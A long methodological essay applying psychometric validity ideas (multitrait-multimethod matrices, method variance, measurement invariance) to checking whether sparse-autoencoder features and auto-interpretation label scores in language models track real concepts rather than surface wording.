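What counts as trait and what as method depends on the tester's purpose. Campbell and Fiske show this with a 1936 study of a social intelligence test. They first treat social intelligence and general mental alertness as the traits, and memory, comprehension and vocabulary tasks as the methods. The three social subtests correlate with each other at only .23 to .31, which is lower than some of their correlations with subtests that share neither trait nor method, so the data do not support a separate social intelligence. When they reanalyze the same fifteen correlations with comprehension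 and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as the methods, both traits show some validity.

### A model of trait, method and error

The four rules give verdicts but no quantities. A simple model supplies them by treating each score as a sum of independent parts. Write a score, scaled to have variance 1, as

$$X = \sqrt{t}\,T + \sqrt{m}\,M + \sqrt{e}\,E, \qquad t + m + e = 1$$

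where $T$ is the person's level on the trait, $M$ is the person's tendency to score high or low on anything measured by this method, and $E$ is random error. Each has variance 1. The shares $t$, $m$ and $e$ are the trait variance, the method variance and the error variance. The correlation between two scores is the average of their product, and independent parts contribute nothing to it, so only shared parts remain:

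| What the two scores share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trait and method (a repeat of the same test) | $t + m$ |
| Trait only | $t$ |
| Method only | $m$ |
| Neither | $0$ |

Reliability is thus $t + m$, so it is poor evidence about meaning. A test with $t = 0.1$ and $m = 0.8$ has an excellent reliability of 0.9 but measures little except a response habit.

The model fails on Campbell and Fiske's table as it stands. For self-esteem and self-disclosure on the written test, $t$ would be .57 and $m$ would be .51. They add up to 1.08, more than the whole variance. The reason is that scores sharing neither trait nor method correlate at .22, where the model requires 0. Let different traits correlate at $r_T$ and different methods at $r_M$, and the correlations become:

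$$\text{trait only: } t + m\,r_M \qquad \text{method only: } m + t\,r_T \qquad \text{neither: } t\,r_T + m\,r_M$$

Subtracting the last from each of the others leaves $t(1 - r_T)$ and $m(1 - r_M)$. On the written test, these are .57 − .22 = .35 and .51 − .22 = .29. With the common .22, they add up to .86, close to the reliability of .89. If the correlations $r_T$ and $r_M$ are not negative, both differences are minimum estimates, because the .22 also contains trait and method variance in unknown proportions.

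Campbell and Fiske make this point about a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge with verbal and pictorial questions. Scores that share only question form correlate at .64 on average, those that share only content at .56, and those that share neither at .47. Dividing by the average reliability of .77 attributes about 61% of the reliable variance to a general component, 21% to question form and 12% to content, close to the estimates they quote from the psychologist Philip Vernon. The large general component might reflect workshop experience, which the test is meant to measure, or skill at multiple-choice questions, which it is not. Distinguishing these explanations would require more distinct methods and traits.

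The subtraction fails in a different way when the two methods contain unequal shares of the trait. For the teacher's ratings, it gives .35 for the trait, .46 for the method and .22 in common, which add up to 1.03, though the shares cannot total more than 1. The model used one value of $t$ for both methods, but when their trait shares are $t_1$ and $t_2$, the trait contributes $\sqrt{t_1 t_2}$ to the correlation between the methods. The teacher's ratings probably contain less of the trait than the test does, so .35 is too high for them.

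*Methodology Review*, Schmitt and Stults's 1986 survey of ways to analyse these tables, shows how researchers apply the subtraction to averages. In one study, five raters judged people on four aspects of job performance. Ratings with neither rater nor aspect in common correlated at .29 on average, ratings by the same rater at .52, and ratings of the same aspect at .42. The general component is therefore .29, and subtracting it from the other two averages gives .23 for the rater and .13 for the aspect. The remaining .35 combines error with any interaction, such as a rater who is generous only about punctuality. These averages also do not show which individual measures are good.

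Interaction can also break the model, which adds the same amount to every correlation between scores that share a method. A method might instead multiply the correlations, raising strong ones more than weak ones. Schmitt and Stults describe models for such cases.

### Factors that come from item difficulty

Most psychologists look for structure with factor analysis, which replaces a large table of correlations with a few underlying variables, called factors, that would produce those correlations. A factor may reflect a trait, but some, called artifact factors, reflect the difficulty, wording or format of the questions.

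Take two arithmetic questions, one that 50% of people answer correctly and a harder one that 10% answer correctly. Suppose they measure exactly the same ability, so that everyone who gets the hard one right also gets the easy one right. Out of 100 people, 10 pass both, 40 pass only the easy one, 50 pass neither, and nobody passes only the hard one. The correlation between the two yes-or-no scores is

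$$r = \frac{P(\text{both}) - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}} = \frac{0.10 - 0.10 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.25}} = \frac{0.05}{0.15} \approx 0.33$$

The correlation cannot be any higher, because at most 10% of people can pass both questions. But two equally difficult questions can correlate at 1.

Suppose a test has two easy questions and two hard ones, all depending on the same ability. The two easy questions correlate at 1, as do the two hard ones, but each easy question correlates with each hard one at 0.33. Factor analysis finds two clusters and needs two factors to describe them. Ferguson's *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty* set out the general result in 1941 that the more difficulty levels a test has, the more factors appear. Three years later, Wherry and Gaylord's *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests* described this as a dilemma for factor analysts,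 since uniform material was supposed to give one factor.

Experienced researchers have misread such factors. The psychologist J. P. Guilford found three factors in a test of hearing discrimination whose questions all had the same content and form. He noticed the role of difficulty but concluded that the same kind of question may measure different abilities depending on how hard it is. *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?* points to Ferguson's result as the simpler explanation.

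In 1945, Carroll suggested using the tetrachoric correlation instead. It assumes that each yes-or-no answer depends on whether a continuous, normally distributed ability exceeds a threshold, and it estimates the correlation between the abilities behind two answers. In the arithmetic example, that correlation is 1 for every pair, so the second factor disappears. *Comparative Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of Binary Items* describes tetrachoric correlations as the standard approach, but notes that judging the number of factors from them lacks a firm quantitative basis. The correlations also depend on the assumed normal distribution and become unstable when very few people give one of the four possible combinations of answers to two questions.

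### Factors that come from wording

Test designers often reverse some of the questions so that people who agree with everything do not get high scores. The reversed wording can create a separate factor, even when everyone answers carefully.

Imagine 100 employees, of whom 25 love their job, 25 hate it and 50 have no strong feelings. The first group agrees with "I love my job", the second agrees with "I hate my job", and the other 50 reject both. Satisfaction here is a single scale with three levels, yet the two answers correlate at −0.33, whereas answers to two strongly positive statements could correlate at 1. The arithmetic is the same as for items that differ in difficulty. Once the tester reverses the scoring of "I hate my job", 75% of people "pass" it and 25% "pass" "I love my job", which limits the correlation to 0.33. *When Two Factors Don't Reflect Two Constructs* (1997) attributes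 item-direction factors to such response patterns and demonstrates them in job satisfaction data. People who overlook a "not" or agree out of habit add to the effect.

The best-known dispute concerns the Rosenberg self-esteem scale, which has ten items. Five are positive, such as "On the whole, I am satisfied with myself", and five are negative, such as "At times I think I am no good at all". Factor analysis often gives one factor for each group. Carmines and Zeller argued in *Reliability and Validity Assessment* (1979) that both factors measure the same trait, self-esteem. They correlated each factor with 16 outside variables and found nearly the same correlations for both. If the factors measured different traits, they should have correlated differently with at least some of those variables.

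This evidence counts against there being two kinds of self-esteem, but it leaves open whether the wording effect is noise. *Longitudinal Tests of Competing Factor Structures for the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale* (Marsh, Scalas and Nagengast, 2010) used four rounds of data from the same adolescents over eight years. Each person's tendency to respond to the wording persisted across rounds, which would be unlikely if it came from passing inattention. The best-fitting models had one self-esteem factor and stable response styles for positive and negative wording.

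A response style that lasts for years is a characteristic of the person, and a researcher may reasonably want to measure it. But it still contaminates the score when the researcher wants to measure self-esteem. The two sides therefore disagree more about the purpose of the test than about the data. Campbell and Fiske made the same point about traits and methods in general.

### Counting factors against random data

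Before interpreting factors, a researcher has to decide how many to keep. Each possible factor has an eigenvalue, the amount of variance it accounts for, where one unit is the variance of a single question or test. Henry Kaiser's widely used rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, since a factor ought to account for more variance than a single question does.

In a finite sample this keeps too many. Unrelated variables show small correlations by chance, and factor analysis picks the combinations that make the most of them. Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, proposed estimating this chance component from random variables and subtracting it. In the method that grew out of this, called parallel analysis, a researcher

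1. computes the eigenvalues of the real data and ranks them,
2. generates unrelated random data with the same number of people and variables, many times over,
3. averages the random eigenvalues at each rank, and
4. keeps the leading real factors for as long as each exceeds the random value of the same rank.

John McArdle's retrospective in the journal Psychometrika describes Horn's own example of 297 people and 65 ability measures. Kaiser's rule kept 16 factors, and the comparison with random data kept 9. According to random-matrix theory, the largest eigenvalue of pure noise is about 2.1 for data of that size, so Kaiser's cutoff of 1 is far too low for the leading factors. McArdle also cites several later comparisons in which Horn's method chose the number of factors most accurately.

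Parallel analysis tests only whether a factor is larger than chance would produce, so it can keep factors that come from difficulty or wording. In the example with two easy and two hard questions, the eigenvalues are 2.67, 1.33, 0 and 0, while those of random data are all close to 1 in a large sample. The method therefore keeps two factors, although there is only one ability.

Some versions shuffle each question's real answers among the respondents, which keeps the difficulty of every question but removes all relations between questions. O'Connor, who distributes software for the method, warns against shuffling when the data are single questions, because factors based on similar distributions can still appear. Difficulty produces such factors through the relations that shuffling removes, so the random baseline contains no difficulty factor to compare with the real one.

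### Models that include method factors

A more ambitious remedy builds the method into the factor model. Each score depends on one trait factor, one method factor and a remainder. Traits may correlate with each other, and so may methods, but traits may not correlate with methods. In principle, this gives the trait and method shares for every measure without requiring equal shares.

In practice the estimates are often unusable. Brannick and Spector (1990), in *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, fitted the model to 18 published tables. The computation failed to settle on an answer for 12 of them, and 17 gave impossible values, such as correlations above 1 or negative error variances. Small samples were not the main reason, since only one of the eight tables with more than 200 people gave a usable solution.

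Brannick and Spector then built artificial tables from known values to see whether the program could recover those values. When all the measures sharing a method depended on it equally, and all the measures of a trait depended on that trait equally, many different sets of values fitted the table equally well. In another run, with two methods, they fixed one parameter at its correct value. The program reported a perfect fit and no warnings, yet most of the other estimates were far from the true values. A good fit therefore does not show that the split between trait and method is right.

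Even when a model has a proper solution, its factors can be mislabelled. In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data* (1989), Marsh examined three studies and found that factors labelled "method" apparently contained trait variance in some of the models. Marsh checked this by adding outside measures that should relate to the traits and testing whether the supposed method factors also correlated with them.

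Marsh preferred to drop method factors and let the leftover parts of scores from the same method correlate freely. This produces fewer impossible estimates and doesn't require each method's effects to come from a single tendency. But it assumes that different methods are unrelated, which would be a poor assumption for the teachers and parents in Campbell and Fiske's table.

The problem is still open. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, note that the full model often fails even on simulated data built to match it, and that experts disagree on which simpler version to use. They return to Campbell and Fiske's rules, but they measure each combination of trait and method with several questions, use a factor model to remove measurement error from the correlations, and compare the groups of correlations with statistical tests. Their example uses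 data from 18,047 students on five characteristics, such as interest and achievement, in each of five school subjects. School subject, which is of interest in its own right, takes the place of method in the table.

### Measurement invariance

The methods so far mostly concern one population. When researchers compare countries, languages or age groups, they also need to know whether a question works in the same way in each. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. For a question $i$ in group $g$, the usual model is

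$$x_i = \tau_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the person's trait level, the loading $\lambda$ is how much the answer rises with the trait, the intercept $\tau$ is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder.

Researchers test this in steps. They first check whether the same questions belong to the same factors in every group. They then require equal loadings, because otherwise a one-unit change in the trait would correspond to changes in the answers that differ from group to group. Next they require equal intercepts, which are needed to compare group averages. A stricter test also requires equal remainder variances. After adding each restriction, they check whether the model fits noticeably worse.

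Suppose a translator renders "proud" in a self-esteem question with a word that sounds boastful. People with the same self-esteem might then answer half a point lower in the translation. The loading could be identical in both languages, so correlations within each language would look normal. Only the intercept would differ, which would show that the lower average comes from the word.

The procedure detects a faulty question by comparing it with the others, so it cannot detect a fault that affects all of them in the same way. If every intercept in the translation drops in proportion to its loading, the data look exactly as they would if speakers of that language had lower self-esteem. The procedure therefore depends on some questions being sound, and evidence for that has to come from outside the model. In large samples, trivial differences become statistically significant, so researchers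 rely on conventional limits for how much worse the fit may get. Full invariance is rare when many groups are compared, and researchers often accept a version in which a few questions may differ.

### How large is method variance?

Campbell and Fiske concluded from their collection that method variance usually exceeds trait variance. They had not searched the literature systematically, and later estimates are lower. Researchers still dispute how much method variance distorts findings, mainly in research on organisations, where one questionnaire often measures both the supposed cause and the supposed effect.

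Podsakoff and colleagues (2003), in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, regard method bias as a serious problem. They cite Cote and Buckley, who analyzed 70 multitrait-multimethod studies and attributed about 42% of the variance in a typical measure to the trait, 26% to the method and 32% to random error. Podsakoff and colleagues trace the bias to several sources, including people's wish to appear consistent, ambiguous wording and the order of the questions. They recommend taking the two measures from different people or at different times where possible, and supplementing this with statistical corrections.

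Paul Spector has long argued that the problem of method variance is overstated. His 1987 paper, *Method Variance as an Artifact in Self-Reported Affect and Perceptions at Work*, found little sign that it biased well-developed scales of job attitudes. *Method Variance in Organizational Research Truth or Urban Legend?* (Spector, 2006) goes further and proposes giving up the term "common method variance". Spector argues that if self-report itself inflated correlations, all self-reports would correlate to at least some minimum degree, but many hardly correlate at all. In one study in Campbell and Fiske's collection, for example, some self-ratings correlated at only .04 and .06, while a questionnaire covering the same traits showed a strong method factor. Spector proposes that researchers instead study the biases that arise when a particular method is used to measure a particular construct.

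Other estimates fall between the two positions. *Method Effects, Measurement Error, and Substantive Conclusions* (2010) reviews multitrait-multimethod research on organisations and estimates method variance at 18%. *Common Method Variance in IS Research* finds method variance in a survey of 227 people, but no substantial bias from it.

The trait-method-error model helps explain why a sizeable method share can distort correlations only slightly in one study and a lot in another. If two traits truly correlate at $\rho$ and the same method measures both, the observed correlation is $t\rho + m$, where $t$ and $m are the trait and method shares of the score variance. The shared method adds $m$, while error and method variance reduce the traits' contribution from $\rho$ to $t\rho$. With Cote and Buckley's figures, unrelated traits appear to correlate at 0.26. Traits that truly correlate at 0.45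 show about 0.45 because the two effects cancel, and stronger correlations are underestimated. If $m$ is lowered to 0.18 and $t$ stays the same, the effects cancel at a true correlation of about 0.31.

A shared method is therefore most misleading when the true relation is close to zero, which is the case that matters for discriminant evidence. The calculation also assumes that the method affects both measures equally. If Spector is right that bias depends on the pairing of method and construct, neither 18% nor 26% can replace a measurement on the scales actually in use.

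## Stating what would count as a semantic feature

The label "backtracking" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify whether a cook's change of plan counts, whether the feature should also fire on Spanish text, or what result would show that the feature detects only the word "wait". Researchers need to settle these points before they see any results, because almost any pattern of firing will fit a one-word label afterwards.

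### Writing the claim before the test

A testable claim states the concept, the renderings it covers and the surface rivals, which are patterns of wording or layout that could produce the same activity. For "backtracking" it might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Concept | The text revises an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information |
| Renderings covered | English prose and numbered steps, with or without words such as "wait" |
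| Renderings not covered | Other languages, source code |
| Surface rivals | "Wait", "but" and "actually"; the first-person style of written reasoning |
| Rule for "active" | The highest strength in the passage exceeds a threshold chosen on other text |

The first row follows Wang and colleagues, who defined backtracking and four other kinds of reasoning without mentioning cue words. The definition has to come from outside the feature's top examples, because a claim that only describes those examples cannot be proved wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a label as weak if it consists only of top examples. They grade it as moderate if the label predicts the feature's activity on unseen passages, with and without the concept. The top grade also requires difficult negative passages and a label that distinguishes the feature from similar ones. They apply separate standards to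 claims that the model uses a feature and claims that editing it controls behaviour, so researchers should state which kind of claim they are making.

Labels usually omit the range of inputs on which a feature works. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* gives the hypothetical example of a "deception" feature that works in English, weakens in Russian and weakens further in Serbian written in Cyrillic. The label names the right concept but doesn't mention the weakening. A narrow range is fine if the claim states it, and an English-language service may only need a feature that tracks deception in English prose. The range also depends on the kind of concept. A feature for the grammatical plural should fire on "mice" and on "sheep" in "three sheep", but not on "lens".

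*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) uses a hypothetical translation model to show why rival explanations matter. In the model's training text, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model use the Spanish masculine article. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, but if it detects men, its activity is no sign of bias. Testing the neuron on passages from the training text can't show which concept it detects, because everyone in that text who fits one concept also fits the other.

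For each rival, a study therefore needs passages that contain the concept without the rival, and others that contain the rival without the concept. Testing every combination soon requires many passages, since five rivals and one concept already give 64 combinations. Most studies will have to test rivals one at a time, and could miss a feature that activates only when two cues occur together, such as "wait" at the start of a paragraph.

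In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before anyone generates the test data. A registered prediction about a feature should include the feature's number and the threshold, because a researcher who tries several of each will eventually find a pair that works.

### Published definitions

Ma and colleagues require a "genuine reasoning feature" to meet three conditions. It must activate reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text. It must not activate on non-reasoning text that merely contains associated phrases, such as "therefore". It must also stay stable when tone, vocabulary or presentation changes but the logic does not. A detector for "wait" can meet the first condition on ordinary data, so telling semantic features from surface-form ones depends mostly on the second condition,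 which calls for discriminant evidence, and the third, which calls for convergent evidence.

The definition contains no numbers, but the test procedure sets thresholds. A false alarm counts only if the feature's strength is above 50% of its maximum, and a miss counts only if the strength on a paraphrase stays below 5% of the maximum. Strengths between the two count as neither, which is lenient. The search is severe, because a language model has up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so a feature that was right on 95% of ordinary passages might still fail. Failure shows that counterexamples exist, but does not measure the miss rate or false-alarm rate.

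Ma and colleagues also accept that wording can be part of how people express reasoning, and that a feature might respond to both a cue and the reasoning around it. Such a feature does not meet their definition, but it is not purely a surface feature either.

Wang and colleagues used a different rule in their census of 1,000 random features. Their judge, a language model, is not shown the dictionary's name or the strengths. To pass, a feature needs a shared meaning that explains at least six of its ten strong examples. Under the instructions, a surface rule disqualifies the feature only if it explains at least eight. A feature with the same fixed phrase in seven examples may therefore still pass.

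This rule suits a census because nobody has to name a concept in advance, but it is a weak definition. The judge sees only passages where the feature fired, so it cannot detect misses. A feature that fires on "wait", "hold on" and "scratch that" might pass as self-correction, because no single phrase covers eight examples. The rule can also be too strict. It classes named entities as surface patterns, so a judge could reject the Golden Gate Bridge feature based on its text examples, even though that feature also responds to pictures.

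Some definitions set a low bar. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) looked for features of five personality traits, using 500 pairs of texts for each trait. One requirement was that a feature fire on at least 80 more of the texts that express the trait than of their counterparts. The selected features still passed after a language model had paraphrased every pair, and the paper takes this as confirmation of their "semantic depth". The feature for openness fired on 208 of the 500 texts that express openness and 113 of their 500 counterparts, a miss rate of 58% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. Calling this feature "openness" would mislead anyone who used it to classify a text.

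Liu and Deng apply "semantic" so broadly because one of their three criteria rewards features whose top ten tokens have similar spellings, such as "http", "HTTP" and "https". A feature that linked "car" with "automobile" would score lower on that criterion. A language model's judgments agreed closely with their classification (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but those judgments were about whether the tokens belonged together, and spelling variants do.

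*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) gives the definition closest to Campbell and Fiske's. It requires a representation to stay stable across paraphrases of the same content and to differ when the content differs. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) builds a similar requirement into the way it learns directions. Both concern representations constructed to meet such a requirement, so neither settles whether a given feature in an existing dictionary meets it. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a feature's meaning by behaviour. It organises its measurements using Judea Pearl's theory of causality, which treats observing a variable and intervening on it as different kinds of evidence.

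### Two meanings of "method"

When the multitrait-multimethod matrix is applied to features, passages replace people, concepts replace traits, and the score is the strength of a feature on a passage. "Method" can then mean two different things.

In Campbell and Fiske's scheme, the method can be the rendering. To test for surface features, the researcher writes the same content in several ways, such as prose and a list, or two scripts, and checks whether the feature ranks the passages in the same order each time. Sripad Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* has a design of this kind. Each of 300 sentences appears in English, in Russian and in Serbian in two scripts. Each version has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes 3,600 texts. Karne compares sets of active features instead of correlating their strengths. The texts would also allow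 the most demanding comparison in Campbell and Fiske's scheme, which checks whether two renderings of one meaning share more features than two meanings in one rendering, but it is not among the study's four main comparisons.

"Method" can also mean the extraction procedure, such as a dictionary trained from another random seed, a probe or a search through single neurons. To test for dictionary artifacts, the researcher keeps the passages the same and checks whether different procedures find the same pattern. In an early informal example, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* found that 7 of 22 safety-related features from the dictionary of 1 million features reappeared in some form in the one with 34 million.

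Whether a feature recurs across dictionaries and methods must be tested separately from whether it tracks meaning, because a feature can pass one test and fail the other. A detector for "wait" would probably appear under many seeds, since the word is frequent and short, and a probe trained on reasoning text could learn the same cue. The results would then agree even though every method had found the word instead of backtracking. Conversely, a feature might respond to backtracking in every paraphrase in one dictionary but split into three narrower features in another. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise note that recurrence across dictionaries does not validate a feature's meaning.

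If a researcher compares one dictionary on prose with another on lists, a low correlation could come from the change of dictionary or the change of format. It is better to vary the rendering within one dictionary, vary the procedure on one set of texts, and report the results in two tables. Even then, a probe trained on the same labelled passages as the feature search is not fully independent of it, just as teachers' and parents' ratings were not in Campbell and Fiske's table.

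### A worked feature matrix

Suppose an online shop has 400 complaints. 
Of these, 100 include only a refund request, 100 only a late delivery, 100 both and 100 neither, so the two concepts are uncorrelated by design. Each complaint has two versions, one in prose and one as a bulleted list. A dictionary has one feature labelled "refund request" and another labelled "late delivery", and each feature's score on a version is its highest strength anywhere in the text.

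Running the same text twice does not test reliability, because a model gives the same activation each time. A useful repeat is a second copy with a different customer name and order number, which should not affect either feature.

The table gives invented correlations for two possible outcomes. It assumes, as in the basic trait-method-error model, that the parts are independent.

| Scores compared | What they share | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
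|---|---|---|---|
| Same feature, same layout, repeated | Concept and layout | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Same feature, other layout | Concept | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Other feature, same layout | Layout | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Other feature, other layout | Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Variance share: concept** | | **0.60** | **0.25** |
| **Variance share: layout** | | **0.30** | **0.55** |
| **Variance share: error** | | **0.10** | **0.20** |

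In outcome 1, the concept accounts for 67% of the reliable variance (0.60 of 0.90). The refund feature's results on prose are closer to its results on lists than to the late-delivery feature's results on prose, as Campbell and Fiske require. In outcome 2, the concept accounts for only 31% of the reliable variance, and the two features' results on the same layout are more alike than either feature's results across layouts. The features therefore measure mostly layout, even though their labels name different concepts.

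The last correlation will rarely be exactly zero. If it were 0.10 in outcome 1, subtraction would leave at least 0.50 for the concept and 0.20 for the layout, plus 0.10 in common. These add up to 0.80, while the reliability is 0.90. The remaining 0.10 would be consistent variance specific to one feature in one layout, as when a feature responds to refund requests only in lists.

Layout can affect these correlations only through differences between passages. Some lists have three bullets and others ten, and two features that respond to bullets will both score higher on the longer lists. If bullets instead add the same amount to every score, the correlations don't change and the matrix doesn't reveal the effect. The added amount appears only in the average scores, like the intercepts in tests of measurement invariance. A monitor with a fixed threshold would raise more alarms on lists, so researchers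 should also compare the averages.

Outcome 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The word "refund" appears in both the prose and the bullets, so a detector for that word could produce the same numbers. The "concept" share is the share of whatever stays the same between the two layouts. To rule out a word detector, the second rendering would have to replace "refund" with something like "I'd like my money back". Each rival explanation in the claim requires its own change of rendering to rule it out.

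### Limits of the analogy

Features are sparse, and low firing rates limit correlations just as item difficulty does. Suppose a researcher records only whether the refund feature fires, and it fires on 10% of the prose complaints and 2% of the lists. The correlation between the two cannot exceed 0.43, even if the feature also fires on the prose version of every list that activates it. Two different features that each fire on 10% of the prose complaints can have a correlation of 1. The comparison therefore tends to overstate the effect of layout.

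The correlation is noisy when a feature fires on few complaints. If a feature fires on 8 of 400 complaints in each layout and 4 of them match, the correlation is 0.49. One more match raises it to 0.62.

Psychologists estimate a continuous ability behind yes-or-no answers by assuming a normal distribution. Features don't require this assumption, because the value the encoder computes before setting negatives to zero is available. Correlating those values removes the limit, but it tests the encoder's direction rather than the feature as the dictionary uses it. A direction might rank passages well even if the threshold sets the feature to zero on every list.

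The passages are not a random sample of anything, either. In outcome 1, half of the complaints contain a refund request. Suppose that in the shop's real mail only 1% do, and that the effects of layout and error stay the same. A yes-or-no concept contributes variance in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of passages that contain it. This falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, so the concept's contribution drops from 0.60 to about 0.024. Its share of the new total is

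$$\frac{0.024}{0.024 + 0.30 + 0.10} \approx 0.06$$

The same feature's concept share is therefore 60% on the test set and 6% in the mail. Shares from two studies are comparable only if the studies use a similar mix of passages, and a share is not a substitute for the miss rate and false-alarm rate on realistic text.

The analogy also works only if content can stay the same when its form changes, and sometimes it can't. In Python, indentation determines which commands belong to a loop, so changing the layout can change the program. A researcher can still rename variables without changing the program's behaviour. Rhyme and line breaks may be part of what a poem conveys, and a feature for sonnets should respond to form. For such concepts, the claim should include the form, and some cells of the matrix will stay empty.

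Whether two sentences mean the same thing is a matter of judgement, even when the sentences are ordinary. Native speakers in Karne's study accepted 96% of the English paraphrases without correction, but 71% of the Serbian ones. Most corrections changed one to three words. A feature that doesn't activate on a poor paraphrase may still be semantic.

### Validity frameworks for interpretability

The most explicit earlier attempt to apply validity theory to interpretability is Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for claims that a particular component of a model carries out a particular computation. It has five types of validity. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* traces construct validity to Cronbach and Meehl and measurement validity partly to Campbell and Fiske. The fifth, interpretive validity, is the framework's own addition and concerns whether the explanation goes beyond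 the evidence.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of sparse autoencoder features rates them "Weak" on all five. Neither the home page nor the case study names an author or institution, so the rating is only as credible as the reasons given for it.

Some of those reasons are good. The case study calls top examples circular evidence for a label derived from them. It suggests checking a "deception" feature against sarcasm, fiction and hypotheticals, which are sensible alternative interpretations. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* adds that researchers must define the construct independently of what their search found, or the later results cannot be interpreted.

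The verdict itself is less informative, because "weak" here largely means that evidence is missing. The case study marks only 5 of the 27 criteria behind the verdict as weak, and 10 as untested, unknown, unreported or not done. The verdict also describes a typical feature, not any particular one. Some entries need updating. The case study lists discriminant testing as "Not tested", although Ma and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both checked reasoning features against text that had the cues without the reasoning. Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* page dates from 16 May 2026, before Karne's work and that of Wang and colleagues appeared.

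The case study includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix with four methods: two dictionary seeds, a probe and an analysis of the model's weights. Only one of the six comparisons has an entry, a "low-moderate" agreement between the seeds. Even a complete matrix would provide no discriminant evidence, because it covers only one concept. It also never varies how that concept is rendered. As it stands, the matrix addresses dictionary artifacts but could not expose a feature that only detects the word "wait".

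Other checklists have a similar gap. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes an automated audit of circuits (sets of components that together perform a task). The audit covers interventions, null baselines, stability across seeds and performance on held-out data. But held-out data from the same source usually has the same wording, so a surface feature can pass. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions (faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability) but do not list discriminant evidence separately. They acknowledge that their thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and need calibration.

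## Checking the labels and scores before trusting them

A label score measures how well a feature's label describes where the feature fires. Researchers often treat a high average score as evidence that a model's parts are interpretable. For example, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average of 0.866 for neurons in a new kind of model, against 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. Guessing gives 0.5. The comparison is informative only if repeating the measurement gives a similar score and a dictionary with no learned structure scores lower.

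### What the four common scores measure

All four scores use a language model as the scorer, and the scorer sees the label.

| Score | What the scorer does | What the score compares |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the feature fires | Correlation between predicted and actual strengths (chance is 0) |
| Detection | Decides which passages fit the label | Activating passages against random silent ones (chance is 0.5) |
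| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens fit the label | Correctly marked tokens against wrongly marked ones (chance is 0.5) |
| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the labelled concept | Whether passages with the concept rank highest by feature strength |

Researchers often report detection and fuzzing scores as an AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher rating than a random negative one. With yes-or-no answers, this is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. To compute purity, they rank the passages from strongest activation to weakest. For each passage that contains the concept, they calculate the share of passages up to and including that one that contain it, then average these shares. If the concept appears in passages 1 and 3 of a list of four, purity is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83.

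A feature can get an excellent detection score under the wrong label. Suppose a feature fires on the word "wait" in 0.5% of passages, all of which contain backtracking. Of the silent passages, where it doesn't fire, 1% also contain backtracking, but in other words. If the label is "backtracking", a scorer that identifies backtracking perfectly accepts every activating passage and 1% of the silent ones, so the score is (1 + 0.99)/2 = 0.995. Yet the feature misses two thirds of the passages with backtracking. These misses hardly affect the score because random silent passages rarely contain the concept.

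Simulation and fuzzing at least test whether a label picks out the right tokens. Given the label "the word *wait*", a scorer would predict a peak on one token, whereas given "backtracking" it might predict activity throughout a correction. This difference favours the correct label only if someone scores both. Purity can reveal that a feature labelled "backtracking" also fires on a recipe that tells the cook to wait, if the sample contains such a recipe.

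The way a test is built can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for a GPT-2 dictionary on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their labels and scores. Wrongly marked examples had 3.6 marks on average, and correctly marked ones had 1.9. Chen reconstructed the marks and applied a rule that used only the mark count and the number of marks used on the wrong examples. The rule was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of example, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had the labels. Simulation had a similar weakness, because most stored examples were 17-token windows centred on the feature's peak. Always predicting a peak on the ninth token gave a correlation of 0.73 without any label.

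The scorers may not have used these cues. When Chen removed the marking cues, the one language model tested scored the same. On ordinary text cut at random points, another scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features, so the labels carried information. The tests also did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. But high scores are weak evidence for a label unless they beat the scores from both shuffled labels and the best rule that ignores labels.

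### How much scores change when the test is repeated

The most detailed study of reliability comes from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They used Pythia-160M, a small open research model, and Apertus-8B, a larger Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. They varied one part of the procedure at a time:

- **Corpus:** the Pile and C4 (two general collections), Wikipedia, or source code.
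- **Draw:** five random selections of 10 passages from a feature's 100 strongest.
- **Explaining model:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Phrasing:** the original label and three paraphrases, scored on the same passages.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

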